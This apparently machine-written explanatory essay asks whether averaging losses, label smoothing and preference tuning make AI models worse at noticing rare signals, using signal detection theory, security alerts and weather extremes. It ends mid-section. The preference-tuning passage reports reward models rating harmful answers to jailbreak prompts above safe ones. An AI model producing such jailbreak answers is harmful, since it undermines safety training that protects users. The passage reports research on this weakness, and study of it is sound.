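# Does training AI models to match typical judgments make them worse at noticing rare signals?

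## Rare signals, and how noticing them is measured

A rare signal is an input or event that seldom occurs and is harmful to miss, such as an attack in a server log or an unexpected finding on a scan. People now use language models and classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) to look for these signals. Developers train most of these models to do well on average, or to give the answers most people prefer. The question is whether that training makes the models worse at noticing rare signals.

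Security alerts illustrate the problem. A large company's security team may get tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of them from genuine threats. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automating this work, cites the breach of the retailer Target as a case where staff overlooked an important alert. Suppose a language model reads the alerts first. It correctly closes alerts for 100 harmless logins, then closes one for a similar login by an attacker. The model was right 100 times out of 101, but the attack goes ahead because a closed alert may get no further review. This example is invented but plausible. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tried five common ways of organising such a model's work, and each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a model that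 removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks.

Miss rates like these don't show why the misses happened, let alone that training caused them. Finding the cause requires some idea of what the training does and a way of measuring noticing that goes beyond counting misses.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. This produces a base model and takes most of the calendar time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an openly documented model family, gives about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages in the 32-billion-parameter version, and about nine days for everything afterwards.

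A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then runs on into governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences. Post-training covers everything that turns the former kind of model into the latter:

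- In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers, and it learns to imitate them token by token.
- In preference tuning, people (or models standing in for them) compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the pairs directly.
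- In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or coding, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, so we can't assume that human preferences explain every miss by a security agent.

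Pretraining, imitation and preference tuning all reward a model for matching what most training examples, annotators or users call for. Training with checkable rewards reinforces correct results instead, but it still adds up the rewards over a set of tasks that usually includes few rare events.

How much damage post-training could do depends partly on what it changes, which is disputed. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages mostly teach it a format for answering. If so, a tuned model that fails to mention an anomaly probably still represents it internally. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and increasingly so as reinforcement learning uses a larger share of compute and changes how models reason as well as how they phrase things.

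### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory developed in psychology in the 1950s as a way to study how people detect faint stimuli. It assumes that each case gives the observer an amount of evidence that can be expressed as a single number. Signals produce more evidence than non-signals on average, but the two distributions overlap. In security monitoring, for example, some harmless events look more suspicious than some real attacks. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

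Sensitivity is how well the observer separates signals from non-signals, wherever the threshold happens to be. (Medical writers often use the word for recall, which is something else.) The usual measure is d', the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting. Neither is directly visible. What one can count is recall, or the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals reported as signals. Writing H for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

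d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The quantity c gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two distributions, and a positive value means reluctance to report.

In an example with made-up numbers, evidence from harmless events follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Evidence from attacks has the same standard deviation and a mean of 2, so d' = 2. The log holds 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events.

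| d' | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 50 | about 2,270 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.0013 | 16 | about 135 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 16 | about 2,270 |

Someone who counted only misses could not tell a raised threshold from a fall in d', because either way 84 of the 100 attacks get through. The remedies are very different, though. If the threshold went up, lowering it to 2 restores the old performance. If d' fell to 1, getting recall back to 0.50 means lowering the threshold to 1, and the false alarms then rise to almost 16,000. So a rise in misses alone cannot show that sensitivity was lost. (One trap in the formulas: c is 1 in the top row and 1.5 in the bottom row although the threshold is the same, because the midpoint between the distributions has moved.)

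Research on human attention ran into this problem too. People who watch for rare targets detect fewer of them as time passes, and psychologists long took this for a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that detection rates alone can't establish such a loss. They add that counting false alarms as well doesn't help when there are hardly any, because the number can't fall much further if the observer becomes more cautious. The same must hold for a cautious AI detector. With the threshold at 3, a test on 500 harmless events would produce less than one false alarm on average.

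Language models can differ in sensitivity and criterion separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Dong and colleagues also retrained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations had been pushed towards acting. This moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity. Supervised training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion. So training can move the criterion alone, at least in open models of modest size, but it doesn't always do so.

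The example assumes equal spreads for simplicity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all of them. The ratio of the spreads, which is 1 when they are equal, was 0.52–0.63 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.77–0.87 for the base model. Unequal spreads can distort before-and-after comparisons. With a ratio of 0.6, moving the threshold in the example from 2 to 3 would raise the computed d' from 2 to 2.4, even with no change in the detector. Results at several thresholds are therefore much safer evidence than a single pair of rates.

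### Base rates and precision

The base rate, or prevalence, is how common the signal is among all cases examined. It decides what an alarm is worth. Precision is the share of alarms that are real signals, and with base rate π it is

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

In the top row of the table the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 50 of roughly 2,320 alarms are real, which is a precision of 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the same detector would score 96%. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests, carries out this conversion for a realistic base rate and arrives at 30,969 false alarms a day for one of its detectors. (When *CORTEX* cites "false-positive rates approaching 99%" in security work, the figure describes alarms that turned out false. In the terms used here that is a precision near 1%, and the false-alarm rate could still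 be tiny.)

Raising the threshold to 3 lifts precision to between 10 and 11%, so anyone who runs such a detector has a real incentive to raise it. Whether they should depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold in the example is the one that makes the fewest errors, about 4.45. There the detector gets 99.9% of cases right but catches fewer than one attack in a hundred. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1, where recall is 0.84 and 16% of harmless events set off an alarm.

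I think of nothing in this arithmetic as peculiar to security logs.

A training objective that counts all errors equally favors leaving rare signals unreported, even if the detector's sensitivity is unchanged.

Rarity also makes testing hard. If a test set contains only ten attacks, a recall estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small open models respond when a software tool fails, at failure probabilities down to 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, random sampling produced no failures, so Mao had to add a second run with guaranteed failures.

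### Calibration and ranking

Many models attach a confidence score to their answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) distinguish two desirable properties of such scores in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Scores are calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are right about p of the time, and discriminative if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

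Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so chance performance is 0.5. It doesn't depend on the threshold. For the detectors in the table, AUROC is 0.92 when d' is 2 and 0.76 when d' is 1.

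A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, a model that gives every alert a 0.1% chance of being an attack has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Conversely, a strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change calibration but never AUROC. As *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) proves, this is because AUROC depends only on which of two cases scores higher, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order for every pair. Squaring, for example, is strictly increasing for scores between 0 and 1. It lowers an attack's score from 0.6 to 0.36 and a harmless alert's from 0.5 to 0.25. The attack still ranks higher, but an alarm set at 0.55 no longer goes off. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that a function that isn't strictly increasing can alter AUROC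 if it maps different scores to the same value, because this creates ties.

Calibration error (ECE) can fall or rise while AUROC barely changes. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, recalibration cut ECE by 54–77% and left AUROC almost unchanged. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, raised ECE for one method from 0.035 to 0.043, while AUROC stayed at 0.722. Evidence that tuning worsened a model's calibration therefore doesn't by itself show that the model became worse at telling rare signals from ordinary cases.

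### Three ways to lose a rare signal

A rare signal can go missing in three ways:

- The model no longer distinguishes it from ordinary cases. AUROC and d' fall, and no choice of threshold makes up for it.
- The model distinguishes it, but the evidence falls below the threshold. A lower threshold recovers the signal, at the price of more false alarms.
- The model recognises it and leaves it out of the report. Here the fault lies in what the model writes, and a change in the instructions may be enough.

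Whether a model seems to notice a signal can depend on whether researchers examine its answers or its internal states. With human judges, psychologists have to infer from the answers how people used the evidence, but researchers can read a language model's internal states directly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the model's answers with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from those states. A probe may separate two kinds of text that the answers mix up or even rank in reverse. Laubrock points out that a biased threshold cannot explain a reversed ranking, because it shifts all cases alike. In such a case, the answers have lost the signal in the sense of the first item on the list, but the information is still inside the model and another method could extract it.

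Recognizing an anomaly and reporting it can also diverge. Mao found that the three models differed in whether they treated an identical tool failure as anomalous at all, which is separate from how much they wrote about it once they did. The study measured explanation length and stated confidence, so it cannot provide hit or false-alarm rates.

The line between a high threshold and an omission is not always clear, because a model that mentions only what seems important enough is applying a threshold to its own report. One test is to ask the model about the item directly, but the question may itself lower the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts changed how readily models refused requests more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Testers therefore need to ask about harmless cases too, to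 see how many of those the model now flags.

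## Losses that average: squared error and label smoothing

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. The loss measures how wrong the model was on one example. A plain average weights every example equally, so cases that appear once in a thousand examples get a thousandth of the total weight, however harmful it would be to miss them.

The useless detector from the last section gives every alert a 0.1% chance of being an attack. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise), is about 0.001. A perfect detector would score 0, so learning to identify attacks can lower the average loss by at most about 0.001. If the model is learning other things at the same time, many of them may lower the loss more.

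Some losses give large errors extra weight. Squared error counts a 10-degree error in a temperature forecast a hundred times as heavily as a 1-degree error. But it counts a forecast that is 10 degrees too low the same on a mild March day as before a deadly heatwave.

### Why squared error favours the mean

For a forecast x of an uncertain quantity Y, the expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

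The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when x is the mean of Y. So a model that minimises squared error learns to output the conditional mean, which is the mean of the possible outcomes given its input.

Suppose tomorrow has a 5% chance of reaching 40°C and a 95% chance of reaching 25°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 25 = 25.75°C, a temperature that cannot occur. Its expected squared error is 10.7, compared with 11.25 for a forecast of 25°C and almost 214 for a forecast of 40°C. An alarm triggered by forecasts above 38°C would not sound unless the chance of 40°C exceeded about 87%.

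A probabilistic forecast preserves the 5% chance of a heatwave. A city should act on that chance if it considers a missed heatwave more than 19 times as bad as a false warning.

The risk still affects the single number, which is 0.75 degrees higher than it would be with no chance of a heatwave. If every day had the same two possible temperatures, the city could set its alarm at 25.5°C. But a day that is certain to reach 25.75°C gets the same forecast as a day with a heatwave risk. No threshold can separate the two, so sensitivity, in the sense used earlier, has fallen.

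Averaging alone doesn't cause this. The Brier score is also a squared error, so minimising it yields a mean. But the mean of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, here 5%.

Reweighting the errors doesn't help much either if the model still has to give one temperature. One alternative to the average loss is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) describes as the average loss in the worst fraction of cases and a natural criterion when high-loss events are rare. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) mentions medical decision support and finance as fields where a small mean loss may hide rare, severe failures. In the heatwave example, minimising squared error over the worst 5% of cases gives a forecast of 32.5°C, which is halfway between the two possibilities and still too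 low to set off the 38°C alarm.

### Extremes in AI weather forecasts

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and many of them minimise squared error. Physics-based models instead calculate how the atmosphere will evolve. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A value in 2020 counted as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, though a single heatwave counts once in every grid cell it covers.

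Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues think the models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. A pull towards the mean would produce much the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

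Experiments that change the loss function are more informative. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that seven models trained on squared error, from five architecture families, all lack fine detail, while three models with probabilistic losses don't have this problem. It also cites an experiment in which Subich and colleagues improved the effective resolution of the AI model GraphCast from 1,250 km to 160 km by changing only its loss. In *FastNet* (2025), a weather model fine-tuned on squared error smoothed out a hurricane and underestimated its peak winds. Fine-tuning with Subich and colleagues' loss recovered the storm's structure, but the model then tended to overestimate winds in extreme events.

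Errors in rainfall forecasts can come from the training data as well as the loss. If a model forecasts a storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain it forecast where none fell. The model scores better by spreading light rain over the whole area. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) points out that a probabilistic loss removes some of this smoothing but can't correct the rainfall errors in ERA5, the data the model learns from.

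The next question is whether the models lose the evidence for an extreme or merely understate it. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022, using forecasts one to ten days ahead. For heat records they found:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Records forecast per record observed |
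|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53% | 35% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecasts too many heat records and the AI models too few, which looks like a difference in criterion. To check this, Biegert and colleagues split a score for extremes into miscalibration and how informative the forecasts remain after recalibration. Informativeness was similar for all four models, though lowest for Pangu-Weather, and miscalibration accounted for most of the differences in score. So real models seem to lose less information than the heatwave example might suggest, presumably because their forecasts usually rise as the chance of a record rises. Lowering the alarm threshold could recover much of the missing recall, but it would also cause more false alarms.

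Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing these AI models with HRES is unfair. The AI models estimate a mean, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which may hit an extreme or overshoot it. They therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts, using the share of forecasts above a threshold as the probability of exceeding it. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a statistical correction. The test covered temperatures over land throughout 2022, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

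For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the statistical correction's was 14% better. For the hottest 1% of temperatures, the AI models' advantage shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at 120 hours. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

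These figures depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of a forecast. That dataset has 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the AI models had the better score at 84 hours. An earlier GenCast, trained on ERA5, did well against ERA5 but badly against the operational analysis, so AI models evidently learn the quirks of their training data.

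Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a fairer test, because neither AI model was trained directly on them. WeatherNext 2 still beat the physics-based ensemble on records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But half of the station records were higher than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events, because they learn from the same history. But for heat in 2022, these models did no worse than the physics-based ensemble. The comparison covers only one year and one variable that changes smoothly over space and time, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for cyclones and extreme rain. It also can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the models differ in other ways. The GraphCast experiment is better evidence of that effect.

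### The forecaster's dilemma

Even if rare events matter most, judging forecasts only on the occasions when one occurred can reward exaggeration. In the heatwave example, someone who forecast 40°C every day would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

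*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a disaster can exaggerate without penalty, because nobody checks for false alarms. A security team that compared detectors only on past breaches would also be ignoring false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison has this weakness. They also reported precision and recall at a range of thresholds, which together account for false alarms, and HRES still beat GraphCast. That result is hard to reconcile with Biegert and colleagues' finding that the models were about equally informative. The two studies used different test years, and their main analyses used different model versions and reference data, so it is unclear whether deterministic AI models are less sensitive to records or only have a stricter criterion.

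A score can also err in the other direction. As one alternative, Biegert and colleagues tried a squared error that counts only the part of a forecast or outcome beyond the record threshold. It penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which is the wrong way round for heat warnings, where a miss is usually the worse error. At longer lead times, HRES does considerably worse on this score than all three AI models.

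Wessel and colleagues avoid the dilemma in their Brier scores by fixing the thresholds in advance and scoring every case. The statistically corrected physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, as few as the AI models, so counting only misses would have made them look equally good. But the ensemble forecast records too often, and its Brier score was clearly worse than the AI models'.

### Label smoothing

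The second example comes from classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Ordinary training with cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Label smoothing makes these targets less extreme. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

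s_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. Developers use the method because it often improves accuracy and calibration.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) examines a side effect of label smoothing. In selective classification, a model answers only when it is confident enough and can pass the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among them. For example, a misread scan reaches a doctor only if the model's confidence in it is low compared with other scans, so the model needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

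Smoothing damages that ranking as follows:

1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds α(p_k − 1/K) to the gradient on the logit of class k, where p_k is the true probability of that class. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers the logit.
2. For the class the model favours, p_k is the probability that the prediction is right. The extra push on the top logit is therefore α(1 − P_error) − α/K.
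3. The α/K part is the same for every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. The remainder is larger when the prediction is more likely to be right.
4. Suppose the model is equally confident about two images, but its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for one and 50% for the other. With α = 0.1, smoothing pushes the top logit down by 0.095 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The better prediction loses more confidence and tends to end up ranked below the worse one.

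If the model fitted the data perfectly, smoothing would preserve the order, because it would shrink all the top probabilities in the same way. The harm arises where the fit is uneven. Rare inputs are likely to be among the poorly fitted ones, so overall accuracy probably understates the harm to rare signals.

Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers of two architectures on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a third model to label the pixels of street scenes. Label smoothing worsened selective classification in every case, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. With a permitted error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed models had to abstain on almost every image. The effect also appeared on smaller images and on tables of customer data, where it was weaker.

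To see what happens with unfamiliar inputs, they mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and accepted only the 10% of predictions in which the model was most confident. For one of the architectures, ResNet-50, the errors among the accepted predictions were:

| Smoothing strength α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 |
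| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 |

At α = 0.1, errors on photographs nearly doubled and errors on sketches quadrupled, even though smoothing improved accuracy over the whole set.

*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fault to the same cause, using a slightly different argument. Smoothing always lowers the logit of the labelled class. When the model is right, this is also the highest logit, so its confidence falls as intended. But when the model is wrong, smoothing penalises the correct class rather than the wrong one it ranked highest. *MaxSup* proposes penalising whichever logit is highest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy to 76.1%, from 75.9% with ordinary smoothing and 74.2% with none. The gain over ordinary smoothing is small, and accuracy doesn't measure how well the model ranks its errors.

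Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation as a repair that needs no retraining. It divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. In smoothed models, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top logit than right ones at the same stated probability, and normalisation gives them lower confidence scores as a result. This brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones, which gained little from it. A strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores can't change AUROC, but normalisation can because it uses information in the logits that the stated probability leaves out.

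Smoothing doesn't always hurt ranking this much. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled, and measured how closely the model's uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreement from item to item. The correlation was 0.49 when the model was trained on majority-vote labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 when it was trained on the full spread of human answers. Smoothing treats every item as equally doubtful, so it can't teach a model which items are more doubtful than others.

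Majority voting removes less common human judgments from the training data, much as squared error removes rare temperatures from a forecast. If annotators split 62, 25 and 13 over three answers, the model is trained only on the first, and changing the threshold later cannot restore the other two to the training data. Averaging alone does not cause these problems. Ordinary cross-entropy and probabilistic weather losses are also averages, but models trained with ordinary cross-entropy rank errors better than those trained with label smoothing, and probabilistic weather losses can keep a 5% chance of a heatwave in the forecast.

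## How preference tuning favours the typical answer

Unlike a temperature record, which gives a weather model the day's actual temperature, a preference label shows only which of two answers somebody liked better, not by how much. Training can disfavour rare but important content both when the reward model learns from such labels and when the language model (called the policy at this stage) learns from the reward model.

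### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which links the scores r of two answers to the chance that an annotator prefers the first:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter. If 73% of labels favour one answer over another, its score is about 1 higher than the other's, and if 95% do, it is about 2.9 higher.

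The policy could then simply maximise reward, but the best policy would give its single highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and argues that nobody would want it even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

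maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. So a reward gap of Δ between two answers multiplies their odds by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148.

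DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model produces a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Because the target is the same, most of what follows applies to both methods.

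### Comparisons leave out the stakes

Annotators often know things that the reward model never sees, such as their own income or health. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This saves most students a little reading time, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

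Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the alternatives.

To see what this does to a warning, take 100 users and two answers that differ only in whether they include it. The warning costs 95 users 1 unit each, in time or needless worry, and gains the other five 100 units each. Its average value per user is

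(−95 × 1 + 5 × 100) / 100 = +4.05

But 95% of labels favour the answer without the warning, so the reward model scores the answer with the warning about 2.9 lower. That score would be the same even if each of the five users stood to gain a million units.

When annotators rank more than two answers, the rankings can slightly reflect the stakes. An annotator who desperately needs the warning may rank it above ten other answers, so it wins ten comparisons. But it can't rank higher than first, so very large gains and losses count for less than they would in an average.

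Squared error would do better here. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings of usefulness learns the average, which is +4.05 for the warning. Averaging turned a 5% chance of a heatwave into a mild forecast, but here the average would still reflect the minority's large gain. However, ratings on a common scale are hard to get, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons can't replace these ratings, because no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons, however many there are.

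This depends on annotators knowing something that the prompt doesn't show. If the prompt says the student's family is poor, annotators need not disagree about mentioning the grant, and the reward model can learn to favour it for such prompts. They also need not disagree if they have only the information available to the model. Someone who knows only that one user in twenty is at risk should prefer the warning, because its expected value is positive. The 95–5 split arises because each annotator judges from their own circumstances.

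When a rare signal is visible in the input, such as traces of an attack in a log or a lump on a scan, the theorem gives no reason to expect competent annotators to prefer a report that omits it. They may overlook the signal, but that is a labelling error and would harm any method that learned from their labels.

Hidden context has measurable effects in real preference data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how often reward models scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for both.

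Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A developer can then judge answers by the bottom of the distribution, which reflects strong objections even if few people hold them. The comparisons evidently already contained these objections, because judging answers this way in one version cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

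### Small majorities become near-certainties

The KL-regularised objective magnifies whatever majority the labels contain. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two possible answers and a share p of annotators who prefer answer y. The optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer, 40% prefer the other, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. The odds in favour of the majority's answer become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives that answer about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and the effect is weakest at 0.1. With the same settings, the warning that 5% of users wanted would appear about once in six trillion answers. Actual training only approximates the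 optimum, so that figure isn't a forecast, but it does show that tuning favours the majority's answer.

For a detector, this is closer to a change of criterion than a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the two possible answers are "suspicious" and "harmless". If 40% of annotators would call an alert suspicious, the policy calls it suspicious about 2% of the time. If 30% would, the policy does so about 0.02% of the time. The first alert still ranks above the second, and with a uniform reference, the policy ranks every pair of alerts in the same order as the annotators' shares do. AUROC is therefore the same whether it is computed from the policy's probabilities or from those shares. But someone who reads only the policy's answers will almost never see either alert called suspicious.

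Majority-vote labels do more damage, because they discard the minority votes before training begins. If developers keep every individual comparison, a Bradley-Terry fit gives a 60–40 split a reward gap of 0.4 and a 95–5 split a gap of 2.9. If they record only the winner, both splits look unanimous, and the fit keeps widening both gaps until regularisation or the end of training stops it. The model can then learn that the 60–40 case was more doubtful only from similar cases where the vote went the other way.

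It is sometimes right to discard minority judgments. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority judgment then removes mistakes, much as a vote does. But when one careful rater in ten spots a real anomaly, that rater's label looks just like one of those mistakes.

Slocum and colleagues also propose a remedy, Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers both varied and likely under the reference model. Their method weights these two effects separately, with α for variety and β for likelihood, so the optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With α = 1 and a uniform reference, a 60–40 split among annotators gives a 60–40 split among answers. In their experiments, quality dropped when they increased diversity that far, and an intermediate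 setting worked best.

### Familiar text

Even when annotators agree on the facts, they may prefer the answer that reads more like what they are used to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias (a different α from Slocum and colleagues'), and ε is noise. The reference is a base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical the text is.

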